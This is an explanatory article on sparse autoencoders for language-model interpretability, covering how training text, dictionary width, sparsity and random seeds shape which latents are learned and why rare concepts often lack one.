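# How training data shapes what a sparse autoencoder learns

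## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and where the text comes in

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a language model into parts, many of which a person can read as concepts. Researchers use SAEs to study how language models arrive at their outputs. The method spread after two 2023 papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues). Researchers train an SAE on the internal activity they record while running text through the language model, so their choice of text affects which concepts the SAE separates out and which it misses.

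### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for it, called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, the activation after each layer has 2,304 numbers. An activation reflects both the token and the text before it, so the word "party" can produce different activations in a contract and an invitation.

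Activations are hard to interpret one number at a time. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of a single neuron, and most neurons are hard to label because they respond to more than one kind of text. In a small model with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, and text involves many more concepts than that. A model can represent more concepts by giving each one its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons, and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes errors when two concepts occur together, but these errors are rare enough to tolerate because most concepts are absent from most tokens. A single neuron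 then contributes to many directions. In the 512-neuron model, for example, the direction for Arabic script draws noticeably on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero. Its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the activation, $\hat{x}$:

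$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each entry $f_i$ is how strongly one latent, a unit of the SAE, fires. The vector $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction. The latents and their directions form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. If three latents fire on a token, the SAE has rewritten thousands of numbers as a fixed offset plus three directions, and a researcher can try to name each latent by looking at the text on which it fires.

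Early papers used the word "feature" both for the SAE's units and for the concepts inside the language model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, calls the SAE's units "latents" and reserves "feature" for the concepts inside the language model. A feature can exist without a corresponding latent.

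Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, averaged over a set $X$ of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\Big)$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term is a sparsity penalty that grows with latent activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE with no such penalty could reproduce its input without disentangling anything. However, training could halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by halving every $f_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each direction at length one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the same group instead multiplied each latent's activity by the length of its direction inside the penalty.

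The text enters through $X$, since it determines which activations the autoencoder is trained on. The loss uses only these activations, with no human labels or list of concepts to look for. A concept that appears on one token in a million has almost no weight in the average, which is one reason rare concepts go without a latent.

Three types of SAE recur in the literature, and they differ in how the encoder sets latents to zero. A ReLU SAE zeroes negative values and relies on the penalty for any further sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values on each token and zeroes the others. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any value below a threshold learned separately for each latent.

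### From documents to a trained dictionary

Training starts with choosing documents. The early defaults were the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of varied text, and OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries on the first 10,000 entries of the Pile, about 7 million activations. Bricken and colleagues used about 8 billion activations from the Pile because the latents looked sharper to them with more data. Lieberum and colleagues used the kind of text that Google used to pretrain its first Gemma models, with 4 billion tokens for the narrowest dictionaries and 16 billion for the widest.

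The choice of corpus can visibly affect which latents a sparse autoencoder learns. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fires on "pone", a fragment of citations to the journal PLOS ONE, and worked out from it that at least one token in 10,000 of the Pile abbreviates the name of a PLoS journal. An autoencoder trained on a corpus without scientific papers would be unlikely to learn that latent.

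If the language model is a chat model, researchers must also decide whether to put the text into its chat template, the markers that show where a user's message begins and where the reply starts. For a chat version of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues put the user marker before ordinary pretraining documents and the reply marker after them. For *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor release for Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned existing SAEs on conversations. They took real user prompts from two public datasets and had the chat models write the replies.

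Next, researchers cut the text into windows of a fixed number of tokens, often 1,024. The window length limits how much earlier text an activation can reflect. They run the language model on each window and record the activations at one place in the network. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that the activations for 8 billion tokens, recorded at a single place in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, take up about 100 tebibytes. Storing them was still much cheaper than running the model again, and it let the group retrain SAEs with different sparsity settings. A team that stores activations this way commits to its text before it settles on those settings.

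Researchers exclude some token positions from SAE training. Lieberum and colleagues dropped the markers for the start and end of a text and the padding that fills out short windows. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a similar rule for start markers and padding. Researchers can also keep only a sample of the ordinary tokens. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages through their model and kept 250 tokens from each, for a total of 10 billion activations.

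Researchers then shuffle the activations, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style, and a batch from a single document would pull the weights toward that document. Bricken and colleagues mixed their activations so that each batch covered many passages. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within buckets of about a million activations. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would add little, but did not test this.

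The last step is to train the SAE, and the remaining data choices are how many activations to use and whether to repeat any. Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps with 8,192 activations per step. They never repeated an activation, which they considered important for good results.

### The model's text, the SAE's text and the text in use

Any result from an SAE depends on at least three bodies of text: the text that trained the language model, the text that trained the SAE, and the text the SAE is later used on. These can differ. Bricken and colleagues trained both their language model and their SAEs on the Pile, which removes one possible mismatch. *Gemma Scope* trains SAEs for Gemma 2 models on text that follows the recipe for Gemma 1, and runs some tests on sections of the Pile. Among those sections, the SAEs damaged the model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems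 and most on Europarl, a multilingual corpus. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the result on Europarl is poor because the training text is mostly English.

An SAE can also be evaluated on different text from the text it was trained on. For *SAEBench*, a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pile in windows of 1,024 tokens but measured reconstruction on OpenWebText in windows of 128. This is fair for ranking SAEs that all had the same training, but the scores do not show how well each one reconstructs text like its training data.

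The text used to train the language model shapes which features exist. The text used to train the SAE shapes which of those features get a latent, and the text later run through the model determines which latents people see firing. This makes it hard to tell whether a latent reflects the model or only the text. Bricken and colleagues tested this by training an SAE on a copy of their language model with scrambled weights. Many of the latents each fired on one particular token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the real model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would supply. They relied on people to interpret the latents. Automated scoring, in which a language model writes a description of a latent and then predicts where it fires, is a weaker guide, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish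 Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores do not separate trained models from random ones.

### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

Researchers usually describe a trained SAE with three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

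where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Always guessing that average would score zero, and a perfect reconstruction scores one.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model's predictions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the procedure, using 1,000 passages from the Pile that the SAE had not trained on. The researchers run the language model normally and record its next-token loss, $H_{orig}$. They run it again with the activation replaced by zeros, which gives $H_{zero}$, and once more with the SAE's reconstruction in its place, which gives $H_{SAE}$. Then

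$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{zero} - H_{SAE}}{H_{zero} - H_{orig}}$$

If 2, 3, 1 and 2 latents fire on four tokens, L0 is 8/4, or 2. If the squared errors add up to 4 and the squared distances from the average activation add up to 40, explained variance is 1 − 4/40, or 90%. If the language model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 when the reconstruction replaces the activations and 7.0 when zeros replace them, loss recovered is (7.0 − 3.2)/(7.0 − 3.0), or 95%.

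Now suppose that on some other text the zeros raise the loss to 11.0 and the other two figures stay the same. Loss recovered rises to 97.5%, although the SAE still increases the loss by 0.2. Comparing this score across texts is therefore risky. Lieberum and colleagues report the increase in loss instead.

Sparsity also trades off against loss recovered. When Anthropic raised the sparsity coefficient from 2 to 10 in one series of SAEs on a four-layer model, L0 fell from about 82 to 9 and loss recovered fell from 96% to 84%. A loss recovered score therefore means little without the corresponding L0. Google's page for one of its Gemma 3 releases, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

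None of the three numbers measures whether the SAE has learned the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, and the restricted versions recovered about as much of the loss. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known true features, and the type of SAE with the highest explained variance did poorly at finding them. So a change of training text that improves reconstruction may not make the dictionary a better list of concepts.

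### Why a concept can seem to be missing

If a researcher finds no latent in a dictionary that fires on sarcasm, the language model may not represent sarcasm. To check, the researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier, to identify sarcastic passages from the raw activations. If the probe fails, the model probably does not represent sarcasm, in which case no change to the SAE's training text will help. However, the model might represent sarcasm at another layer or in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

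If the probe succeeds, the feature is there and the dictionary may lack a latent for it. SAEs normally lack latents for some features. *SynthSAEBench* gives its SAEs fewer latents than there are true features, to match SAEs for language models, which it describes as always having too few. McDougall and colleagues list how much SAEs miss as an open problem. A wider dictionary, or training text in which the concept is more common, might supply the missing latent.

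The concept may also be present but spread over several latents, so that no single one matches it. Karvonen and colleagues test for this by choosing the one, two or five latents whose activity differs most between passages with and without the concept, and training a probe on only those. If five latents detect the concept well but one detects it badly, the concept is spread out rather than absent. Adding latents to the autoencoder can cause this. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one that fired on all text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that decodes to readable text.

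The sparsity penalty can also scatter a concept across latents in a less orderly way, called absorption. When one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the SAE can reduce the penalty by using the "pig" latent to represent both concepts, so that the "mammal" latent doesn't fire on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words beginning with S that might fire on 95% of such words but fail on an arbitrary 5%, where other latents fire instead. They count such a failure as absorption only after checking that a probe on the raw activations can still identify the first letter.

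## Why rare concepts get no latent of their own

An SAE usually has fewer latents than the language model has features, so training tends to give latents to the features for which a latent reduces the loss most. In a simplified case, one can calculate how much a latent for a given concept would reduce the loss, and the reduction depends heavily on how often the concept appears in the training text.

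### What one latent saves

Suppose every concept has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. One concept appears on a share $p$ of tokens, and each time it adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation. Because the directions are at right angles, the squared errors for different concepts add up, so we can analyze each concept separately.

If no latent covers the concept, the reconstruction misses the whole vector, which costs $a^2$ on every token where the concept appears. Now add a latent with the concept's direction, at length one. If it fires at strength $f$, the cost becomes

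$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

This is lowest when $f = a - \lambda/2$. The latent fires a little below the true strength because the penalty charges $\lambda$ for each unit of activity. The cost is then $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$, and the saving, averaged over all tokens, is

$$p\left[a^2 - \left(\lambda a - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right)\right] = p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best firing strength is zero and the latent saves nothing.

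With $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 4$, the latent fires at 8 and reduces the loss from 100 to 36 each time the concept appears. If the concept appears on one token in a thousand, the average reduction is 0.064 per token. If it appears on one token in a million, the average reduction is only 0.000064, and the concept would need a strength of about 255 to reduce the loss as much as the common one.

A dictionary of $M$ latents therefore reaches its lowest loss by representing the $M$ concepts that reduce the loss most. Sharing a latent between two concepts that never appear together does not help. A direction halfway between them captures only 7.07 of each concept's strength of 10, so the latent reduces the loss by about 26 each time either concept appears. If the two are equally common, one appearance of each gives a total reduction of about 51, less than the 64 from a latent that represents only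 one of them.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a simpler version in which every concept has strength one and its latent reproduces it exactly. Each latent then lowers the loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary of $N$ latents covers the $N$ most frequent concepts. When strengths differ, a strong rare concept can outrank a weak common one, but strengths probably vary much less than frequencies, which span many orders of magnitude in text.

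The SAE's training text directly controls only the frequency $p$ in the formula. Researchers can raise $p$ by changing the mixture of text. For example, SAEs trained on chat text capture a chat model's refusals better than SAEs trained on web text.

### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

How large would a dictionary have to be to reach a very rare concept? An illustration with made-up inputs gives the scale. Suppose that 50 concepts are active on the average token, that there are 10 billion concepts in all, and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the $i$-th most frequent item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$:

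$$p_i = \frac{c}{i}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 50$$

The sum of $1/i$ up to 10 billion is about 23.6, so $c$ is 50/23.6, or about 2.1. A concept seen once in a billion tokens therefore ranks about 2.1 billionth. If all concepts were equally strong, a dictionary would need about two billion latents to include it. The total number of concepts has little effect on this rank, which would be 1.8 billion if there were a trillion concepts.

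The formula fails for the most common concept, which it predicts will appear on 200% of tokens. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) avoided this problem by replacing $i$ with $i$ plus an offset, and fitted the new formula to the firing frequencies of latents in published SAEs. The offset was about 6.8 for a model the size of GPT-2, and the exponent was about 1, as in Zipf's law. With that offset, the most common concept in the illustration appears on about 30% of tokens, and the once-in-a-billion concept ranks about 2.4 billionth. The fit was close overall ($R^2$ of 0.982) but poor for latents ranked below about 20,000, which fired less often than the curve predicts. Latent firing frequencies are also only a proxy for how often the model's features occur.

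### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best measurements come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. Many of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) |
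|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The researchers looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and estimated each one's frequency by searching for the name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt ending in its name and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described each latent based on the text it fired on, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions referred specifically to the concept.

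Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely did not. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little rarer than one mention in 12 million tokens. After the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the results for the three dictionaries fell roughly on a single S-shaped curve.

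The Zipf illustration predicts a cutoff near one in 6 million tokens for 12 million live latents, so the real dictionary had latents for rarer concepts than that. This is probably because counting names understates how often a latent is useful. For instance, many country latents also fired on passages that described the country without naming it. Differences in strength between concepts would also help explain why a concept's chance of having a latent rises gradually with its frequency rather than at a sharp cutoff.

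Templeton and colleagues also looked for latents representing the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60%. They concluded that the model probably contains many more features than they had found. By their rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. It also needs a lot of training text, since the 16 billion tokens used to train the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries would include such a concept only about 16 times.

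The reconstruction can still contain some information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two latents could identify together, one for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state.

A larger weakness of the frequency results is that they don't separate the effect of the SAEs' training text from the effect of Claude 3 Sonnet's. The two texts closely resembled each other, so a concept that was rare for the SAEs was also rare for the model. The model may represent such concepts weakly, which would lower $a$ as well as $p$. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that changes the SAE's data while keeping the model fixed.

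### Leaving one class out of training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained SAEs on the activations of DINOv3, an image model, for photographs from ten classes. They then trained other SAEs without one of the classes, the tench (a freshwater fish), and tested how well the latents could still detect it. DINOv3 was the same throughout, so any difference came from the SAEs' training.

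They scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are tench) with recall (the share of tench examples flagged). With tench in the training data, a single latent of a TopK SAE scored 0.98. Without it, the best detector required several latents to fire together and scored 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The ReLU detector that scored 0.74 had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so it was nearly always right when it flagged an example but missed 39% of the tench. Detection of the other nine classes barely changed.

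The SAE's own data therefore determined whether it learned a latent for tench or only a partial substitute built from latents learned on other images. The substitute is also less useful than one would expect from its score, because Zhang and colleagues used labelled examples to select its latents. Someone browsing the dictionary without labels would have little reason to connect those latents with tench. Tench was also an easy case, since it was the class that a simple linear classifier could separate most cleanly from the others. A less distinct concept might have a worse substitute.

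*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) attributes one retrieval failure to a concept's rarity. Very few birds in the collection of photographs it used have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that attribute showed it.

### Rare concepts also train slowly

A rare concept can go without a latent even when the dictionary has room for it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features, using SAEs with 3,200 latents. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples down to one in 300,000, it recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. Three other types of SAE recovered only 7–9% in the second test, but they had also failed when all features were equally common, so rarity alone cannot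 explain their results. All four types explained 71% of the variance in the second test, so explained variance did not show how many features were missing.

Rare concepts get no latent of their own partly because SAEs learn them slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* shows that, for an isolated feature, the average update to its latent's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. If a million features follow Zipf's law, plain gradient descent takes at least a million times as long to correct the slowest direction as the fastest. With Adam, the optimiser many SAEs use, the ratio is still at least a thousand under simplifying assumptions. The paper introduces a training method that compensates for frequency. On artificial data with one latent per feature, this method detected the rarest quarter of features better than every SAE in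 the comparison. It also replaces the encoder, so the frequency correction may not account for all of the gain.

Ayonrinde suggests that slow training can also get worse over time, because a latent that fires rarely gets few updates, so it becomes less useful and fires even less, until it dies. Dead latents reduce the benefit of a wider dictionary. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was eight times as wide as the next largest but had only about four times as many live latents.

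### Latents that go to common features

The savings formula assumes that one latent is enough for each concept. Some features may need more because they vary continuously. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a point on a circle, which takes up two dimensions instead of one direction. Researchers call such a feature a manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, each latent covered an arc, and adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly as the arcs shrank. The circle could take dozens of latents before the improvement stopped.

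Small gains on a common feature can outweigh the gain from representing a rare concept. Suppose that a manifold feature appears on one token in ten, and that one more latent lowers its loss by just 0.001 each time. That latent lowers the average loss per token by 0.0001. A latent for a concept of strength one that appears on one token in a million can lower it by at most 0.000001, a hundred times less. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues in which only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million features, because almost all the other latents went to the manifold.

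Whether this happens depends on how fast two quantities fall. In their model, the frequency of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the dictionary's width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

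With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide would cover only about five times as many features.

The evidence that real SAEs lose capacity this way is weak. The circle experiment kept every point at the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, as it would if a feature were sometimes strong and sometimes weak, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. Tiling should also produce tightly packed latent directions, but they found few in Gemma Scope. Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less helpful because it conflicts with their own formula. In Gemma Scope, firing frequency falls with rank to a power between −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The formula sets that power equal to $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the SAEs would be in the harmless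 case.

There is better evidence that common concepts take up extra latents by splitting into narrower concepts, as base64 did in the 512-neuron model. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that wider dictionaries often gain many such latents. But some of the extra latents represent new concepts. The two larger Sonnet dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

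### Concepts that occur together

The formula also treats concepts as if they appeared independently. If two concepts of strength 10 always appear together, they add a combined vector of length 14.1. With $\lambda = 4$ again, a single latent in that direction reduces the loss by $(14.1 - 2)^2$, or about 147, each time they appear, while two separate latents reduce it by 64 each, or 128 in total. Training would merge the concepts even with latents to spare, because the penalty is lower for one strong latent than for two weaker ones. Separate latents become more worthwhile when the concepts sometimes appear apart in the text.

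A rare concept can also distort the latent of a common one. Suppose the rare concept has no latent and appears only alongside the common one, on 5% of its tokens. Squared error is then lowest when the common latent's direction tilts slightly toward the rare concept. As a result, the latent adds a little of the rare concept whenever it fires, including on the 95% of tokens where the rare concept is absent. *SynthSAEBench* lists this mixing, called hedging, as a known effect of correlated features, and builds correlations into its artificial data so that researchers can study these effects.

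### How many features a model can hold

The estimate of a billion latents for a once-in-a-billion concept assumes that the model has a feature for that concept. One objection is that a model's parameter count limits how many features it can hold, because the parameters have to store when each feature applies and what follows from it. If each feature took even a few parameters of its own, Gemma 2 2B, with fewer than three billion parameters, could not hold billions of features. Concepts rarer than some threshold would then have no feature in the model, and extra latents would have no new features to represent.

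A lack of room for distinct directions is probably not why rare concepts get no latent of their own. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that with a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, the typical feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The benchmark's own 16,384 features overlap about as much in 768 dimensions.

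The objection is weaker if features share parameters than if each needs its own. A model could also represent a rare concept as a combination of more common features, as in the New York example, so there would be no separate feature for a latent to match. The London result doesn't rule this out, because Claude 3 Sonnet must store the names of the boroughs somewhere to list them, but it doesn't need a separate direction for each one in its middle layer. Probes on the raw activations could help determine whether the missing 40% of boroughs have their own directions.

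Compute and memory also limit how many latents an SAE can have. An SAE with a billion latents for Gemma 2 2B would have about 4.6 trillion weights in its encoder and decoder, more than a thousand times as many as the model itself.

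## Measuring how a dictionary changes when its training text changes

In the tench experiment, the researchers knew which latent to look for. Usually a change of training text could affect any latent, so researchers have to compare whole dictionaries. They first have to look for each latent's counterpart in the other dictionary, because latents have no fixed order. Shuffling an SAE's latents leaves its output unchanged, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in another.

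### Finding counterparts

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents' decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

For each latent in one dictionary, researchers find the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other. A latent counts as matched if that similarity exceeds a threshold, often 0.7, and the matched fraction is the share of latents that are matched.

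A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched latents can still differ noticeably. But 0.7 is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the closest of 12,288 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with a given latent.

With this method, several latents can share one counterpart. One-to-one matching rules that out, and there are two ways to do it. A greedy method pairs the two most similar latents, sets them aside and repeats. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two dictionaries have three latents each, with these cosines:

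| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

When matched by highest cosine, A1, A2 and A3 all match B1, and the matched fraction is 3/3. The greedy method pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.30 and A3 with B3 at 0.15, so the fraction is 1/3. The Hungarian algorithm does not use the best single pair, A1 with B1. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, which raises the total cosine from 1.35 to 1.80 and the matched fraction to 2/3.

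For dictionaries of equal width, it may matter little whether latents are matched by highest cosine similarity or by the Hungarian algorithm. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) got almost the same matched fraction both ways, because the algorithm gave most latents their nearest neighbour. The choice matters more when widths differ. In an experiment on GPT-2 small, 3,141 latents of a 12,288-latent dictionary had a match in a 3,072-latent dictionary, so some of them must have shared a counterpart, which the Hungarian algorithm does not allow.

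A latent's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction, so Paulo and Belrose compared both. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on encoder weights and once on decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict score alongside the looser one based on the highest decoder cosine similarity. Matched fractions from different papers are often not comparable because the papers use different matching criteria.

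Researchers can also compare latents by running both SAEs on the same text and correlating how strongly the latents fire on each token. If one latent fires at 0, 3, 0 and 1 on four tokens and another at 0, 6, 0 and 2, the correlation is perfect. This works even for SAEs trained on different language models, whose directions have no common coordinates. But the result depends on the text. A latent for Paris and a latent for European capitals would look identical on text that mentions no other European capital, and a latent that fires once in a million tokens can be compared reliably only over many millions of tokens.

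### Changing only the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, so measuring the effect of a change in training text requires a control in which the SAE is trained on the same text again with a different seed. Suppose half the latents in a dictionary trained on legal text have no counterpart in one trained on web text. If two dictionaries trained on the same web text with different seeds also differed by half, the first result would be little evidence that the legal text had an effect.

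Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using different random seeds but the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. By their strict definition, two SAEs with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. The cosine similarities between paired latents fell into two groups, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so most unmatched latents were far from meeting the definition.

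Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these fired rarely, and the latents that fired least often tended to have no counterpart, which fits the slow training of rare concepts. But many other unmatched latents fired more often than latents found in all nine dictionaries.

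Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict where it fired with about 87% accuracy. Its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. If the two SAEs had been trained on different corpora, a researcher could easily have attributed this latent to the difference in text. The same control applies to claims that training on a single domain produces new latents.

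The seed effect also depends on the SAE's design. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier work on GPT-2 found over 90% agreement, but it used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents. Among TopK SAEs, agreement fell as the dictionary became wider or as K increased, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a loss with many local optima, and suggest that TopK makes this worse because its output jumps when one latent replaces another in the top K. A seed baseline measured on one type of SAE therefore can't be used for another.

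Two dictionaries can have a low matched fraction and still capture the same information. In a four-dimensional space, for example, two sets of four perpendicular directions can be arranged so that every direction in one set has a cosine of either 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the other. None would match at 0.7, yet both sets can reconstruct exactly the same vectors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines whether something like this happens in real SAEs. According to the summary in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), the latents that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small subspaces that reappear across seeds.

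This is reassuring for someone who needs the reconstruction, but less so for someone who wants to name individual latents. *Position* (2025), a paper on consistency between training runs, argues that the field should prioritize agreement on the latents themselves and proposes a standard score for it.

### Changing the corpus

The experiment on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, used 73 SAEs to compare the effect of the corpus with the effects of other settings. The standard SAE was a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents and K of 16, trained on layer 8 using 128-token windows of OpenWebText. A latent counted as matched if its highest decoder cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. Each comparison below changed one setting and used OpenWebText unless the corpus was the setting being changed.

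| Setting changed | Matched fraction |
|---|---|
| Corpus: TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| Corpus: TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| Corpus: TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15% |
| Corpus: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Corpus: the Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| K: 16 and 64 | 43% |
| K: 16 and 32 | 55% |
| Seed | 55% |
| SAE type: TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU | 54–60% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so K can vary from token to token. Changing the SAE type reduced the number of matches no more than changing the seed did, but every change of corpus reduced it far more.

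TinyStories makes the effect look larger than it would be for ordinary corpora. It consists of synthetic children's stories with simple vocabulary, so it lacks most of what a web corpus contains. The five corpus comparisons average 17%, 38 percentage points below the seed comparison. Only two of them exclude TinyStories, and those average 27%, or 28 points below. About a quarter of the average gap therefore comes from including TinyStories, and the rest remains between broad collections of text.

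The seed comparison is also an imperfect baseline because both SAEs were trained on the same documents, while two corpora differ in their documents as well as their kind of text. Training SAEs on two separate samples of OpenWebText would show how much the choice of documents matters by itself.

The SAEs for different corpora also started from the same random weights, which would make the corpus effect look too small. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that decoder directions tend to stay near their starting points. Suppose two latents start in the same direction, each ends with a cosine of $c$ to it, and the two corpora pull them away in unrelated directions. The cosine between them is then $c^2$. If $c$ is 0.84, $c^2$ is about 0.71, which is high enough to count as a match. This does not inflate matches between SAEs with different seeds. Gemma Scope's SAEs also all started from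 the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this is why other researchers found close matches between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers.

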